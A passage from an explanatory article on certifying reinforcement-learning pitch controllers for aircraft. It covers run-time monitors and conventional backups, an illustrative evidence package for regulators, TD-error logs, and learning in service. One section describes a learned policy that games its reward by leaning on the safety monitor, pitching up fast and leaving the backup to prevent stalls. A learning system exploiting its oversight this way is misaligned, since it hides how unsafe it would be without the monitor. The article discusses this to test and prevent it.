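They also avoided neural networks, because the switch has to be easy to verify. Their learner adds up weighted features such as the drone's velocity, the wind, and the direction and distance to the nearest boundary. In simulation, the learned switch consistently outperformed one designed by hand. But a switch learned in a simulator inherits the simulator's errors, and the switch is one of the parts that need the highest assurance. For the pitch controller, a formula that engineers can derive and check would be easier to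 defend.

### A policy that relies on its monitor

A learner that trains with a monitor may come to rely on it. If the reward depends only on how quickly the nose reaches its target, with no penalty for takeovers, the policy can pitch up as fast as possible and leave the backup to prevent the stall. It would perform well in training and produce few or no accidents, yet trigger the backup in every steep climb.

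This would invalidate the earlier calculation's figure of one dangerous command in 100 hours. If the policy issued ten such commands per flight hour, the protection would have to fail no more than once in 10 billion takeovers. The policy would also be much more dangerous if the monitor failed.

Squires and colleagues' simulated drone seems to have learned to avoid triggering the full recovery manoeuvre, which interrupted its task. A takeover that sets the learner back may therefore discourage it from relying on the monitor. But a low number of takeovers does not show how the policy would fly without the monitor.

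An applicant could test this in a simulator by switching the monitor off, flying the frozen policy through the same conditions and counting how often it crosses the limits. The applicant could then compare that count with the count for a second policy trained without the monitor. If the first policy crossed the limits far more often, the designer could add a penalty for each time the monitor takes over and train the policy again.

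### When the backup fails too

The backup is most likely to be needed in the conditions that are hardest for any controller. The iced wing described earlier stalls at 10.5°, so a monitor with a limit of 14° would switch to the backup only after the stall. If a sensor read 3° too low, the monitor would not switch until the true angle of attack was 3° above its limit.

Designers can reduce these shared failures by giving the monitor separate sensors and comparing their readings. An ice detector could trigger a lower limit of 9.5°, or the approval could exclude flight in icing. The backup could also move the whole tailplane if the elevator fails, although tailplanes usually move more slowly than elevators. These measures cover only failures that someone has foreseen, so other conditions that mislead the policy could still affect the backup.

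### What an applicant could submit

The example here is an airliner's learned pitch controller, which explored only in a simulator. The developers have frozen it and added a monitor and a conventional backup. The following package draws on both routes. Its details are illustrative, and no authority has agreed to it.

| Evidence | What it could contain |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Hold pitch within 3° between stated speeds and altitudes, but not during take-off, landing or icing |
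| Safety assessment | The effects of an unwanted dive or loss of pitch control, and the assurance level of each part |
| Reward | The formula, the reason for each term, and tests for chattering or other unwanted behaviour |
| Training environment | The simulator's code, its errors against flight data, and the ranges of gusts, weights and delays |
| Exploration record | How the learner chose its actions, how often it visited each part of the envelope, and a log of TD errors |
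| Repeated training | Results from several runs with different random starts |
| Frozen policy | The network's weights, its response time, and proof that the aircraft's computer gives the same commands |
| Independent verification | Random and targeted tests, with the worst results and statistical margins as well as averages |
| Run-time assurance | Level A evidence for the monitor, switch and backup, including tests with faults |
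| Flight tests | Results at each stage of the envelope and the number of takeovers |
| Plan for service | How the airline will detect changed conditions, report takeovers and install new versions |

Repeated training is worth including because reinforcement learning results can vary widely between runs, as SAC's did on the simulated Citation. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* lists the additions that AI requires, including evidence that training is documented and acceptably repeatable.

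The log of TD errors is useful as a guide to where the other evidence may be weak. The developers should calculate it by flying the frozen policy with its final value function, because errors from early training describe policies that no longer exist. They should also record the number of steps. An extract might look like this:

| Angle of attack | Steps recorded | Average absolute TD error | Possible reading |
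|---|---|---|---|
| 2–6° | 4,000,000 | 0.3 | Well covered and predictable |
| 8–10° | 600,000 | 1.9 | Well covered but noisy, so engineers should find out why |
| 12–14° | 400 | 0.2 | Too little data to judge |

The last row is the most worrying, despite having the smallest error, because at 50 steps a second it covers only eight seconds of flight near the stall. The verification team could use the log to choose extra tests at 8–14°, and the designer could keep the policy out of the highest range until there is more data.

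The log does not give a probability of failure. If none of the 400 steps led to a loss of control, and each was an independent trial, the true chance of losing control could still be as high as about 0.75% per step at 95% confidence. That limit depends only on the number of steps, so a smaller average error would not lower it.

Some designs also use the value function during operation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case, describes an agent with a frozen policy that shows its estimated future reward to the human air traffic controller as a live confidence signal. For a flight controller, this signal could be misleading, because a low value may be a confident prediction of a bad result and a high value may be wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

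### If the controller kept learning in service

Much of this package describes one fixed policy. Under the Delft proposal, any change at level A would require a new certification. The hybrid controller tested in the Citation simulation adjusts its network 100 times a second, so it would produce 360,000 new versions an hour, too many to certify one by one.

The monitor and backup would then have to keep the aircraft safe however the policy changed, because the rate of dangerous commands measured before approval would no longer apply. They would also have to stay fixed themselves. The applicant would need to limit how far and how fast the policy could change, and to stop a faulty sensor from corrupting the learning. If the backup took over too often, the aircraft could return to the last approved version of the policy.

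Aircraft in a fleet would also learn from different flights and end up with different policies, so an accident investigator would need a record of which version the aircraft was using at every moment.

A more cautious option is to let a new policy learn in the background while the approved one flies. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA's proposed Issue 03 includes "shadow operations" of this general type, so that developers can gather data in real conditions. Engineers could compare the two policies' commands on thousands of flights without risk. But the recordings, like any made under a frozen policy, would not show what effect the new policy's commands would have had.
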